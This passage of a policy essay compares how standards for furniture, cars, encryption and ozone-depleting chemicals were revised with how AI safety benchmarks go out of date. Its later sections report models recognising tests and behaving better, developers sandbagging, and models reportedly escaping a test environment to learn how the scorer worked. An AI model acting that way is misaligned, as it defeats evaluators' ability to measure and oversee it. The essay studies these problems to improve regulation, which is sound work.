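| Two headlamp beams | 2006: adaptive headlamps allowed in Europe | 2022 | 16 years | No test that satisfied NHTSA |
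| Regular password changes | 2010: North Carolina study | 2017 | 7 years | Habit and other organisations' rules |

Of the three cases, passwords best support Duan's view that measurement can expose a bad standard. Security specialists had recommended regular changes for decades without measuring how much they hindered an attacker. An earlier survey by Adams and Sasse had hinted at a problem, since half of its 139 respondents said they used related passwords. But the survey could not show how easily a program would guess a user's next password. The North Carolina researchers measured this, and NIST reversed its advice seven years later. NIST also had an easier task than California's bureau, because no large industry depended on expired passwords for its income.

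A better benchmark would have helped California in 1975, when the bureau chose to test the foam by itself. AI regulators could make a similar mistake by testing a safety filter separately from the product that uses it. After 1983, however, the bureau's main problem was no longer a lack of measurements, and the chemical companies would have disputed the results of another benchmark too. The standard changed when a newspaper made the subject embarrassing and the governor intervened.

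With headlamps, NHTSA needed a measurement for a different purpose. Toyota and European regulators already knew that adaptive beams worked, but NHTSA wanted a repeatable procedure for distinguishing good systems from bad ones, and writing it took years. The agency might have acted much sooner if an accepted benchmark had existed in 2013, provided that carmakers could afford to run it on every model or the agency accepted results for the headlamp alone.

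All three rules were chosen for this comparison because they are known to have gone wrong, so they can't show how often standards outlive their evidence. They are also a poor guide to the causes. Suppose that 20 out of 200 safety standards became outdated and stayed in force, and that industries had defended 14 of the 20. This would point to lobbying as a cause only if industries had defended a smaller share of the other 180 standards, which worked well. If they had defended 126 of those, the share would be 70 per cent in both groups, and lobbying would not explain why the 20 went wrong.

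Hindsight also makes the delays look simpler than they were. Later studies agreed with Babrauskas, which makes it easy to count the delay from his 1983 paper, but an official reading it that year had only one set of experiments and could reasonably have asked for more. A cautious official might have counted from a later date and found a shorter delay. The opposite error is also possible, because some bad standards will never be recognized as failures. If nobody had burned a whole chair, TB 117 might still have a good reputation, since deaths from furniture fires were falling anyway as smoke alarms and safer cigarettes became common.

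## Three regimes revised as technology improved: crash ratings, encryption and the ozone treaty

European crash ratings, American encryption standards and the treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals have all become stricter as better technology appeared. Each had a procedure for replacing its requirements. The rules on sofas, headlamps and passwords either lacked such a procedure or used it slowly. These three regimes are well known because they worked, so they can show how to organise revision but not how often it succeeds.

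### Stars for new cars in Europe

Euro NCAP, whose members are European governments, motoring clubs and consumer groups, crash-tests new cars and rates their safety in stars. It published its first results, for seven small cars, in February 1997. Global NCAP's *Euro NCAP Marks 20th Anniversary Of Life-Saving Crash Tests* reports that two cars earned three of a possible four stars, another four earned two stars, and the Rover 100 earned one. Manufacturers attacked the tests. According to The AA's *20 years of Euro NCAP* (2017), they claimed that only a car like a battering ram could pass and that nobody could make a four-star car.

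Five months later the Volvo S40 earned four stars, the only one of 13 family cars to do so (Euro NCAP, 1997). Cars take much longer than that to develop, so Volvo probably did not design the S40 in response to the ratings, and the test revealed a level of safety the company had already reached. According to the European Commission, manufacturers later suggested that small cars could not be expected to earn five stars, until the Renault Modus did so in 2004.

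Competition did much less for pedestrians. On the S40, none of the tests for an adult's head or legs met the limits in proposed legislation. Some ten years after the launch, the Commission called the industry's response on pedestrian protection very poor. Fewer than 7 per cent of cars had earned three stars for it, only one had earned four, and the Commission expected improvement only once a new law applied. Car buyers are presumably more willing to pay for their own safety than for the safety of people they might hit. AI developers could similarly lack a strong commercial incentive to prevent misuse, since the victims are often not their customers. In 2009 Euro NCAP combined its separate ratings into one and set a minimum for each part, so a manufacturer that wanted five stars could no longer neglect pedestrians.

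The ratings depend on physical measurements, such as how far a frontal crash compresses a dummy's chest. *Implementation of Equitable Occupant Protection in the Euro NCAP Consumer Rating Scheme*, by Ellway, Sandner and colleagues, gives the original limits for the mid-sized male dummy as 22 millimetres, which corresponds to a 5 per cent risk of serious injury, and 50 millimetres, a 50 per cent risk. A car earned full marks for compression below the lower limit and none above the upper limit. Euro NCAP reduced the upper limit to 42 millimetres, a 25 per cent risk, in 2015 and the lower limit to 20 millimetres in 2026.

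### How Euro NCAP revises its tests

Euro NCAP now revises its whole rating scheme every three years. For the 2026 version, a group of its members' representatives drafted the tests and pass marks between mid-2022 and late 2023, and the board approved them in December 2023. Manufacturers then had two years to prepare. Euro NCAP's *Rating Review 2023* (2023) explains that the group based the pass marks on predictions and the results of recently tested cars, because few cars had gone through the previous tests. Some pass marks rise in steps. A five-star car needs 60 points out of 100 for "safe driving" in 2026, 70 in 2027 and 80 from 2028.

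Euro NCAP (2025) described this revision as its largest since 2009. Drivers had complained about irritating warnings from driver-assistance systems, so testers now also judge these systems on public roads. *Euro NCAP and the New Era of Vehicle Safety Assessment* (van Ratingen, 2025) reports that work on the 2029 version had begun by November 2025. Ratings expire after six years, and in the third quarter of 2025, 16 per cent of new cars registered in the EU and the UK had an expired rating.

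The procedure is lenient in some ways. Euro NCAP's *Vision 2030*, the plan behind the revision, acknowledges that negotiations over the 2023 tests led it to postpone several requirements and soften others. It also describes a policy of adjusting pass marks to "keep the 5 stars within reach". Three out of four cars rated in the last six years have five stars, so a buyer comparing new cars learns little from the stars alone. Ellway's co-authors, who wrote on behalf of the groups that develop the crash tests, include engineers from Volvo and a maker of airbags and seat belts. The engineers' knowledge helps Euro NCAP judge what is feasible, but their involvement also gives the industry a say in its own marks.

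Several features that Euro NCAP had rewarded are now compulsory. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019) requires new cars to have automatic emergency braking, emergency lane-keeping and intelligent speed assistance, which alerts a driver who exceeds the limit. Before the EU adopted the law, the Commission assessed whether such features were feasible and mature enough to require. This is close to the sequence Duan describes, but it was slow. Euro NCAP had promoted speed assistance since 2009. It became mandatory for new vehicle types in 2022, according to the European Transport Safety Council's *Euro NCAP* (2026). The law's new features became mandatory on all newly made vehicles in July 2024, according to the Road Safety Authority's *General Safety Regulation (GSR2)*, an Irish government guide.

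Once the law requires something, Euro NCAP can stop rewarding it. Regulation now includes a crash at 50 kilometres per hour into a rigid wall, so in 2026 Euro NCAP replaced its own version of that test with one at 35. Many injuries happen in less severe crashes, and Ellway and colleagues hope the new test will encourage seat belts and airbags that adapt to a person's size. The Commission can also update many of the law's technical requirements without a new act of parliament, and it must report by July 2027, and every five years after that, on how well the features work.

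Van Ratingen, who runs Euro NCAP, says it has helped to save an estimated 135,000 lives, but nobody can separate its effect with much confidence from the effects of legislation and better roads. The Commission reports that cars with three or four stars are about 30 per cent safer in collisions with other cars than those with two stars or no rating. This suggests that the stars reflect real differences in safety, although the better-rated cars may also have been newer or heavier.

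### The side nobody tested

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, found that manufacturers can design cars narrowly around a test. Since 1995 it had driven cars into a barrier covering 40 per cent of their front, and eventually almost all did well. In 2012 it added a harder test in which the barrier covers only 25 per cent, on the driver's side, so the impact bypasses most of the structure that absorbs a crash. Most cars did badly at first. By 2016, 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 models, and almost three-quarters of these then earned the top rating.

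IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports passenger-side crash tests of seven small SUVs that had top ratings for driver-side protection. Only the Hyundai Tucson earned the top rating again. Three were rated "acceptable", two "marginal" and one, the Toyota RAV4, "poor". The barrier pushed 13 inches further into the RAV4's cabin than it had on the driver's side. With the bumper covers off, only two of the seven looked different on the two sides, so an inspector would have missed most of the problem.

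The manufacturers were not necessarily being cynical, because IIHS had encouraged them to strengthen the driver's side first if that let them improve more cars quickly. Its reason was that every car has a driver but not always a passenger. The engineers also repeated the older 40 per cent test on the passenger's side of two models, and both did well. They attributed this to crash tests in countries that drive on the left, where testers crash the other side. Only IIHS ran the 25 per cent test, so manufacturers had no such reason to build symmetrical cars for it.

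IIHS added a passenger-side test in 2017 and required a good or acceptable result for its highest 2018 award. Ten of the 13 midsize cars in the first group earned the top rating, according to IIHS's *Ten out of 13 midsize cars earn good ratings* (2017). These cars were newer than the seven SUVs and of a different type, so comparing the two results does not measure the improvement exactly.

Mays, writing for the car-shopping site Cars.com, reported that IIHS had considered a cheaper remedy, testing one side at random, as it already did for roofs. Suppose strengthening the second side costs a manufacturer $10 million and a bad rating costs it $30 million in sales. If the tester picks the side at random, leaving one side weak has an expected cost of $15 million, so the manufacturer strengthens both, and the tester still crashes only one car.

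IIHS also retires tests that have become too easy. In 2022 it dropped its first test of automatic braking, which was run at low speeds with only a car as the obstacle. The replacement goes up to 43 miles per hour and adds a motorcycle and a lorry trailer. IIHS made the new test a condition of its top award a year after introducing it, when more than 70 per cent of the 2025 models it had tested already scored well enough to meet the condition (IIHS, 2026). Introducing a test before requiring it gives manufacturers some warning and shows IIHS how demanding the requirement will be.

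### A crash-test institute for AI

*The Case for Prioritizing the Creation of an AI Benchmarking Consortium* (Frazier, 2023) proposed a similar institute for AI. Frazier argued that AI laboratories know far more about their systems than regulators do, and that laws passed without that knowledge might protect established companies or discourage research into testing. The consortium would keep developing new tests, monitor AI's effects on society, and publish results that ordinary people could understand. It could be public, private or a mixture. Frazier thought it would be cheaper and less controversial than a new regulator, although the carmakers' reaction in 1997 suggests that ratings which affect sales can also be controversial.

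Frazier attributes IIHS's success to its testing facilities, its expert staff and the public trust it earned through financial independence. The staff and the public trust would be hard to reproduce. AI companies offer experts high salaries and the best equipment, so he expects the consortium would at first have to compete on pay. For funding, he suggests AI insurers, if such a market develops, a trust set up by the largest laboratories, or money from the Federal Reserve, which funds the US consumer-finance regulator.

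Insurers would be the closest match, because they lose money when a car crashes and so want accurate tests. A trust could stop laboratories from withdrawing their money after a bad result, but it would not give them a reason to look for one. Even insurers care mainly about losses they might have to pay for, which may exclude the worst catastrophes.

Frazier acknowledges that car crashes are immediate, visible and familiar, while harm from AI may take decades to develop and confuse even experts. This difference weakens the comparison more than he allows, because IIHS can check its ratings against thousands of real crashes. If cars with good ratings killed as many people as cars with poor ones, insurers would notice. Nobody could check a test for a rare AI disaster this way. He offers the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus as an example of a suitable benchmark, but it measures progress towards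 human-level reasoning, so a high score does not mean that a system is safe.

### Replacing a cipher

A cipher scrambles data with a secret key, and an attacker who tries every possible key will eventually find the right one. In 1977 NIST, then called the National Bureau of Standards, adopted a cipher developed by IBM as the Data Encryption Standard (DES). Its keys were 56 bits long, so there were 2<sup>56</sup>, or about 72 quadrillion, possible keys. The cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman objected that year that a machine costing about $20 million could find a key within a day.

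As chips became cheaper, DES became weaker at a fairly predictable rate. NIST reviewed it every five years and renewed it in 1983, 1988 and 1993. In 1993 the cryptographer Michael Wiener published a design for a $1 million machine that would find a DES key in three and a half hours on average. Five years later the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, built a key-search machine for under $250,000 and found a key in 56 hours. The machine tried about 90 billion keys a second, so searching all of them would have taken just over nine days. DES was not replaced in time, despite scheduled reviews and an exact measure of its strength, because no successor was ready.

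NIST had started looking for a replacement in January 1997. It invited anyone in the world to submit a cipher with keys of at least 128 bits, on condition that the winner would be free to use. Fifteen designs qualified in 1998. Their inventors and other cryptographers then attacked them in public, and some found a weakness in one design, Magenta, at the conference where its inventors presented it. NIST chose five finalists in 1999 and selected Rijndael, by the Belgians Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, in October 2000. It became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) in 2001. The 1998 machine would need about 10<sup>20</sup> years to try every 128-bit key.

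The contest gave each team a reason to find faults in its rivals' work, so NIST got a great deal of expert testing for free. Safety benchmarks rarely create this incentive. A developer that wants to lead a ranking gains more from improving its own score than from showing that a competitor's score is misleading.

Retiring DES took longer than choosing its replacement, AES. NIST withdrew DES in 2005 but let agencies encrypt data with Triple DES, which applies the cipher three times, until the end of 2023, 22 years after AES became the standard.

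### Preparing for quantum computers

Public-key methods such as RSA let people who have never met exchange secrets and sign documents. RSA relies on the fact that it is hard to split a very large number into its prime factors. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a sufficiently large quantum computer could do this quickly. Nobody is known to have built one, but Entrust's *How to Migrate Your Platform for Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) warns that attackers are already collecting encrypted data to read later. Entrust sells products for the transition, but the danger is real.

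The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed the urgency of replacing old encryption as an inequality. Let x be the number of years that data must stay secret, y the years it will take to replace the encryption, and z the years until someone has a quantum computer that can break it. If x + y > z, some data will become readable too soon. A hospital that needs 10 years to change its systems and must protect records for 15 years is already late if the computer arrives in 20.

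NIST therefore had to replace these methods before they failed. It asked for candidates in 2016 and accepted 69 the next year. In July 2022 it selected four to standardise and kept four others under study, including SIKE, which was attractive for its small keys. Within weeks, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru recovered a key for SIKE's lowest security level in about an hour on one core of an ordinary processor. Their attack relied on a theorem from 1997, and the method behind SIKE had been public since 2011. Earlier in 2022, Ward Beullens had broken the weakest version of Rainbow, a finalist, in a weekend on a laptop.

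More than a decade without a successful attack was therefore poor evidence that SIKE was secure. NIST avoided damage because it had not yet standardised SIKE and had alternatives based on different mathematics. It published three standards in August 2024. ML-KEM is for exchanging keys, while ML-DSA and SLH-DSA are for digital signatures and rely on different mathematical problems from each other. In 2025 NIST chose HQC as a backup for ML-KEM.

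*Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*, a NIST draft by Moody, Perlner and colleagues (2024), sets out a timetable for retiring the older methods. Versions with 112-bit security, including the common RSA-2048, become "deprecated" after 2030 and "disallowed" after 2035. Stronger versions have only the 2035 date, according to the copy of the timetable in PQC Countdown's *NIST's Roadmap*. Encryption Consulting, a security firm, says that organisations may still use a deprecated method, with restrictions, but that NIST no longer approves a disallowed one for any use. The firm also reports that the White House budget office has told agencies to follow the draft and finish the change by 2035.

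The timetable was still a non-binding draft when Encryption Consulting described it. *NISTIR 8647, Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, 2024) invited comments, and Mike Gardiner replied that it seemed odd for a method to be acceptable until a few months before NIST disallowed it. He suggested deprecating everything in 2030 or 2033. His objection is reasonable, because an organisation that buys equipment in 2034 gets no official warning that the equipment is about to become obsolete.

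### Tightening the ozone treaty

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once common in refrigerators, aerosols, foam and solvents for cleaning electronics. They destroy the ozone in the upper atmosphere that protects people from ultraviolet radiation. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, industrialised countries agreed to freeze their use of five CFCs at 1986 levels, then cut it by 20 per cent from mid-1993 and 50 per cent from mid-1998.

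The treaty defines a country's consumption as production plus imports minus exports. It multiplies each chemical's tonnage by its ozone-depleting potential, the damage a tonne does compared with a tonne of CFC-11. A country that used 1,000 tonnes of CFC-11, with a potential of 1, and 500 tonnes of CFC-113, with a potential of 0.8, would start from 1,400 weighted tonnes. A 50 per cent cut would leave it 700. This is a performance standard for countries, which could choose which uses to give up and begin with those that were easiest to replace.

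The ozone treaty requires its member countries to assess at least every four years whether its controls are adequate. They appoint panels of experts on atmospheric science, environmental effects, and technology and economics, who report on the latest evidence. Many of the technology experts have come from companies that used ozone-depleting chemicals. In *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), Edward Parson argued that their participation was central to the treaty's success, because engineers working on the same problem exchanged solutions and told governments how quickly each industry could change.

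The countries can then tighten the limits on any chemical that the treaty already controls. They try to reach consensus, but if they fail, the present rules allow a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developing and industrialised countries. The decision, called an adjustment, binds every member about six months after formal notification, even those that voted against it. No parliament has to ratify it. The countries used this power twice in the first five years.

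| Meeting | CFC limits for industrialised countries, compared with 1986 |
|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | 50% cut from mid-1998 |
| London, 1990 | 50% cut by 1995, 85% by 1997, phase-out by 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 75% cut by 1994, phase-out by 1996 |

Substitutes had arrived faster than many people expected. Early in 1988 the telephone company AT&T announced that a solvent from citrus peel could replace CFC-113 in cleaning some electronics. That March DuPont, the largest manufacturer of CFCs, said it would stop making them. The substitutes were only part of the reason for the tighter limits, because scientists had also found stronger evidence that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone hole. The treaty itself probably sped up the development of substitutes, since the cuts it had already scheduled guaranteed a market for them. Developing countries had until 2010 to phase out CFCs, and a fund that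 richer countries paid into covered much of their cost.

Some of the replacements, hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. The original treaty did not control HFCs, so the countries could not restrict them with an adjustment. They needed an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. They adopted one in Kigali in 2016, and it took effect in 2019. An AI regulator might likewise have the power to tighten a limit on harmful chemistry advice but need a new law to deal with a hazard the existing law did not list.

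Scientists can also detect cheating by measuring the atmosphere. In 2018 they reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, although countries reported almost no production. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and the emissions later fell.

### What the procedures have in common

In each regime, people other than the regulated firms have the last word on the measurements, and revision does not depend on a scandal.

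| Regime | Who measures | What prompts revision | Who decides | What happens to the old rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euro NCAP | Its test laboratories | A three-year cycle | Its board | Ratings expire after six years |
| IIHS | Its own engineers | Most cars doing well, or a gap in the tests | IIHS | It drops the test or stops counting it |
| Encryption | Cryptographers worldwide | Periodic review, a successful attack or an expected one | NIST | Agencies get a date to stop using it |
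| Montreal Protocol | Expert panels and atmospheric scientists | An assessment at least every four years | Member countries | Tighter limits replace it for every member |

The people who revise the rules also don't need a legislature's approval each time. Crash-test organisations can do this easily because their ratings are voluntary. NIST's encryption standards mainly bind federal agencies, although many companies follow them. Only the ozone treaty combines quick revision with binding limits, and countries had to agree in advance that a later majority could overrule them. A government that wanted an AI benchmark to become law as quickly as Euro NCAP changes its tests would have to persuade its legislature to give up similar control over later revisions.

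These organisations did not wait for perfect replacements, but they usually had evidence that somebody could meet the new requirement, from cars already on the road, ciphers that had survived public attack or substitutes in use. This supports Duan's claim that measurement reveals what is achievable.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Volvo and Euro NCAP mean the same thing by a millimetre of chest compression, and two laboratories can measure the CFCs in a sample of air and get nearly the same result. Developers and regulators agree far less on what counts as a deceptive answer from an AI model. Physical measures also took work, and some remain unfinished. Ellway and colleagues say that no dummy can measure every risk of injury, and that Euro NCAP must make the dummies' readings more repeatable before it can adopt better chest criteria.

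Encryption is the closest parallel to AI safety, because in both, failing to break a system does not prove that it is secure. SIKE is a warning against trusting a model just because testers have found nothing wrong with it so far. But anyone could run the attack that Castryck and Decru published and see whether it produced the key, whereas experts may disagree about whether dangerous advice from an AI model would work. A published cipher also stays the same while people study it, but a developer can update a model the day after a test. Euro NCAP already has a mild version of this problem because manufacturers now change cars through software updates, which it admits challenge the idea of a valid rating.

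All three regimes change slowly compared with AI. NIST took almost five years to produce AES and more than seven and a half to publish its first post-quantum standards. An AI developer may release several generations of models between two Euro NCAP revisions. But much of the delay gives manufacturers time to redesign cars, replace equipment or rebuild factories. An AI developer can add a filter or adjust a model's training much faster, so a regulator could reasonably give months of notice instead of years. For AI, designing a trustworthy new test would probably take longer than complying with it.

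The biggest difference between crash tests and AI safety benchmarks is that a car does not detect that it is being crash-tested. Even the RAV4's weak side resulted from its designers' choices, and it would have crumpled in the same way on a road. Volkswagen's diesel cars were an exception among vehicle tests, because their software switched on the full pollution controls when it detected an official emissions test. On the road, some models emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides, until regulators exposed the fraud in 2015. Engineers had to write that software deliberately, whereas a language model may detect from the wording of a request that it is being tested and answer differently without anyone having intended it.

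Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests came to light after researchers measured its cars' exhaust on ordinary roads. Euro NCAP now also uses road driving to check whether cars read speed limits correctly. The equivalent for AI would be to examine a sample of real conversations. But people tell chatbots about their health, work and families, so an evaluator would need much stronger privacy protections than a road test requires.

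## How AI safety benchmarks mislead and go out of date

When a regulator makes a benchmark a legal minimum, the benchmark's faults become part of the rule. Some faults exist from the start because the questions never measured the intended harm. Others develop as models improve, questions leak into training data and people find new ways to misuse AI.

Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, reviewed about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024 that criticise benchmarks for problems ranging from careless labelling to companies gaming the results. They started with well-known critical papers, followed up references and later citations, and kept only works whose main subject was a problem with benchmarks. The review is therefore useful for identifying possible problems, but it can't show how common they are.

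### What a safety score leaves out

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring how common the problems are by classifying 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*. Of these, 170 test for risks that researchers already understand, usually with fixed prompts. Another 33 search for new variations on known problems, for example by generating attacks automatically, and only two look for unforeseen behaviour.

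For 166 of the benchmarks, the main or only result is the proportion of answers that pass or fail. Only 36 distinguish between degrees of harm, and just 14 of those give a principled reason for how they do so. Suppose one model produces an insult in 50 of 1,000 tests, and another explains how to make a nerve agent in 10 of 1,000. The second model gets the better pass-fail score, and a 2 per cent limit on failures would ban the first and approve the second.

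Most scores also leave out how often people make each kind of request. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying a model's failure rate by how often such requests occur in real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku, an older model from Anthropic, refused 97.8 per cent of test requests about self-harm and 95.1 per cent of hateful ones. Hateful requests were almost three times as common in a collection of real chatbot conversations. The calculation gives about one unsafe answer on self-harm and seven on hate for every 100,000 requests of all kinds. The estimate is rough because people who want a harmful answer may word their requests differently from researchers and try again after a refusal.

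The review gives an obscure benchmark the same weight as one that every developer uses. It therefore describes the benchmarks researchers build, which may differ from those that influence decisions.

Some safety benchmarks may mostly measure how capable a model is. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues gave each of dozens of language models a single capability score, based on its results on standard tests, which were weighted to explain most of the variation between models. They then compared these scores with the models' scores on safety benchmarks. The correlation was about 0.8 for TruthfulQA and for ETHICS, a test of moral judgement, but much weaker for some measures of bias. It was strongly negative for a test of dangerous knowledge, because more capable models had more of that knowledge.

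If a requirement used a benchmark like TruthfulQA, a developer might meet it by training a bigger model, without working on honesty. The public could still benefit, because a more knowledgeable model may give fewer false answers. But the developer would have trained the bigger model anyway, so the benchmark would not create the competition over safety that Duan wants.

More recent results suggest that this criticism applies less to tests of whether models refuse harmful requests. *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade, 2026) tested 14 models with a new version of a 2024 refusal benchmark, scoring each answer from 0 for full compliance to 1 for refusal. Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, averaged 0.53, the same as the much more capable Gemini 2.5 Flash. Mistral Large came last with 0.17.

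Refusal tests still become outdated when harms change. The new version added 21 categories of risk to the original 314, including autonomous cyberattacks and the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). A developer could have met a standard based on the 2024 list without anyone testing its model for the added risks.

### When every model scores well

A saturated benchmark no longer tells the best systems apart. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured saturation in 60 text-based benchmarks, most of them tests of capability. They took the gap between the best model's score and the fifth-best model's, and divided it by the gap's standard error to get a ratio R. Their saturation index is:

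e<sup>−R²</sup>

An index near 1 means that the leading models' scores are too close to tell the models apart. The index was at least 0.7, which the researchers class as high, for 29 of the 60 benchmarks. The proportion was 43 per cent among benchmarks less than two years old and 55 per cent among those more than five years old, but this difference could be due to chance.

The figure of 29 depends heavily on how the researchers calculated the standard error. They replaced the number of questions with its square root so that a few enormous benchmarks would not distort the results. Suppose the best model scores 95 per cent and the fifth-best 93 per cent on a test with 10,000 questions. Their method calculates the error as if the test had 100 questions, so R is about 0.6, the index is 0.70 and the benchmark counts as highly saturated. With all 10,000 questions, R is about 6 and the index is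 practically zero. When the researchers tried the full number of questions, the benchmarks' order changed little, but only 18 per cent stayed in the same category. The study therefore ranks benchmarks by saturation more reliably than it counts the saturated ones.

Saturation can be good news when a benchmark tests for a minimum requirement. Every guard rail should withstand 200 pounds, and it doesn't matter that the test can't distinguish a good rail from an excellent one. Akhtar and colleagues also point out that saturation may mean models have mastered the task.

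When harms are rare but serious, small differences in refusal rates matter. A model that refuses 99.9 per cent of dangerous requests lets through a tenth as many as one that refuses 99 per cent. On a test of 200 independent requests, the model that refuses 99 per cent would have about a 13 per cent chance of a perfect score.

Developers may also stop publishing scores on a saturated benchmark. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found no reported scores for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5 on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, or on the mathematics test MATH-500. It cautions that developers may omit scores for reasons other than saturation, such as cost or marketing. A regulator that had based a requirement on MMLU would have no current scores for some of the best models unless the law made developers report them.

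### Leaked questions and training for the test

Developers train language models on text from the web, which can include published test questions and discussions of the answers. In 2024, Jacob Haimes and colleagues wrote new questions in the style of the TruthfulQA benchmark and checked that the new set was statistically indistinguishable from the original. Some models scored up to 16 percentage points higher on the original questions.

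Suppose the law requires a score of 80 per cent, and a model would score only 70 on questions it had not seen. If it has memorised the answers to a third of the questions, it will score 80 and pass. An equally good model would fail if its developer had removed the questions from its training data. If the regulator bases the required score on the best results, leaked questions could also lead it to demand a level of safety that no developer has reached.

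Developers can train for a test without copying its questions. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Llama 4, which Meta tuned specifically for conversational benchmarks. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it.

A developer can also raise its score without changing the model. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both got a perfect 1.00 in the *AIR-BENCH Live* tests because a filter blocked every request before it reached them. This is a legitimate way to score well, since the filter also protects the public from people who use the service. But the researchers didn't measure how many harmless requests the filters would block, and the scores don't measure how the models would respond if somebody got past the filter. A regulator that set its limit at the best result would require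 1.00 without knowing how that would affect ordinary users.

### Models that recognise a test

In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues examined whether language models can tell tests from real use. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from tests and real use. Their results imply that, given one example of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would correctly identify the test 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people. Newer models are probably better at this.

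A safety test will understate a model's misbehaviour if the model recognises the test and behaves better because of it. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it might be in a test in about 13 per cent of transcripts from an automated safety evaluation. When the company's researchers suppressed internal activity associated with recognising tests, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. A model that gives harmful answers to 5 per cent of requests in ordinary use could therefore pass a standard with a limit of 2 per cent. If it recognises four-fifths of the test requests and refuses all of those, evaluators will measure a rate of 1 per cent.

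Eriksson and colleagues cite research showing that a developer can program a model to underperform on tests, a practice known as sandbagging. A developer could do this on a test of dangerous capabilities to avoid the obligations that a high score would trigger.

Models that can use tools may also interfere with a test directly. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* mentions reports that OpenAI models escaped from a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the July 2026 attack and reported in August that it seemed to be aimed mainly at finding out how the evaluation's scorer worked.

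### How long a flawed benchmark lasts

Duan expected bad benchmarks to do little lasting damage. She argued that a benchmark must get several things right to become influential, and that critics can easily expose a bad one. SWE-bench is a test case for this claim, although it measures coding ability rather than safety.

Each SWE-bench task starts from a real problem reported on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The model changes the code, and automatic tests check whether the change works. Some of the original tasks were faulty, so in August 2024 OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that people had checked. AI developers soon used it routinely to advertise new models.

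OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) called the benchmark "increasingly contaminated" because models had been trained on some of its problems. OpenAI had also audited 138 tasks that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4 per cent of them, or 82 tasks, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. Those tasks make up at least 16 per cent of the benchmark. If correct solutions always failed those tests, no model could score above about 84 per cent without learning which solutions the tests accepted.

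OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement because its tasks were longer and more realistic. The pass rate of leading models on its public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too and withdrew the recommendation in July 2026, about five months after making it.

Duan was right that critics can expose a faulty benchmark. OpenAI even stopped using a test on which its own models did well, although it had less to lose once scores were near the maximum. Some coding agents had been able to look up the official solution in a project's later history. NIST explains that the SWE-bench project published logs of the agents' work, so outside volunteers could check how much this had affected the rankings.

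But it took 18 months and a detailed audit to discredit SWE-bench Verified, even though it had many expert users. It is also much easier for a programmer to prove that a test rejects a correct solution than to prove that a benchmark has misjudged whether an answer was deceptive. SWE-bench Verified has not disappeared, either. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page but still describes its own evaluations on it.

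MMLU has lasted even longer. It appeared in 2020, and Indian developers were still reporting scores on it in 2026. San Joaquin and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found errors in 57 per cent of the virology questions it examined and estimated that 6.5 per cent of all MMLU questions had errors. For models that score above 90 per cent, errors in the benchmark may therefore account for much of the remaining gap.

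According to San Joaquin and colleagues, developers have several reasons to keep an old benchmark. Replacing it interrupts the rankings, casts doubt on earlier claims and makes some internal tools less useful. A legal requirement to use the benchmark would add another reason. If an agency had started writing SWE-bench Verified into a regulation in August 2024 and taken only two years, the rule would have come into force six months after OpenAI abandoned the test.

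### What benchmark developers use themselves

Some benchmarks may escape criticism because few people use them. In *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who had developed safety benchmarks on subjects such as mental health, bias and toxic language. None used published benchmarks in their own safety evaluations. Those with industry experience relied on user logs, feedback and red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave.

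Several of the developers didn't know whether anyone was using their benchmarks, so they had little reason to maintain them. Only one regularly updated his. He estimated an expiry date for each set of questions because he believed a question is valid only until its author shares it with someone. He also suspected that companies often publish safety benchmarks for public relations.

The developers differed on what to do when people disagree about which answers are harmful. One had organised training sessions and several rounds of labelling because even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree. Another thought such disagreement reflected real cultural differences that a benchmark should record. A regulator would have to settle the question to decide which answers counted as failures.

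The researchers interviewed only five people, whom they recruited through their own contacts and social media. None specialised in biological weapons or deceptive AI, where practice may differ. The interviews can't show how most companies evaluate safety, but they suggest a problem for Duan's cycle. If companies improve their products with private tests and publish benchmark scores mainly for publicity, regulators may not learn from those scores what the companies can achieve.

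### Whether any test in advance can be enough

Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues argue in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) that no benchmark can currently assure a regulator that a model will be safe after release. They contrast AI with cars. Physics explains why a car that withstands a crash at 100 kilometres per hour should also withstand one at a lower speed. Nobody has a comparable theory of why a language model refuses a request, so a good result on one set of prompts does not guarantee a good result on prompts that evaluators left out. A regulator that approves models based on benchmarks will therefore approve some unsafe ones.

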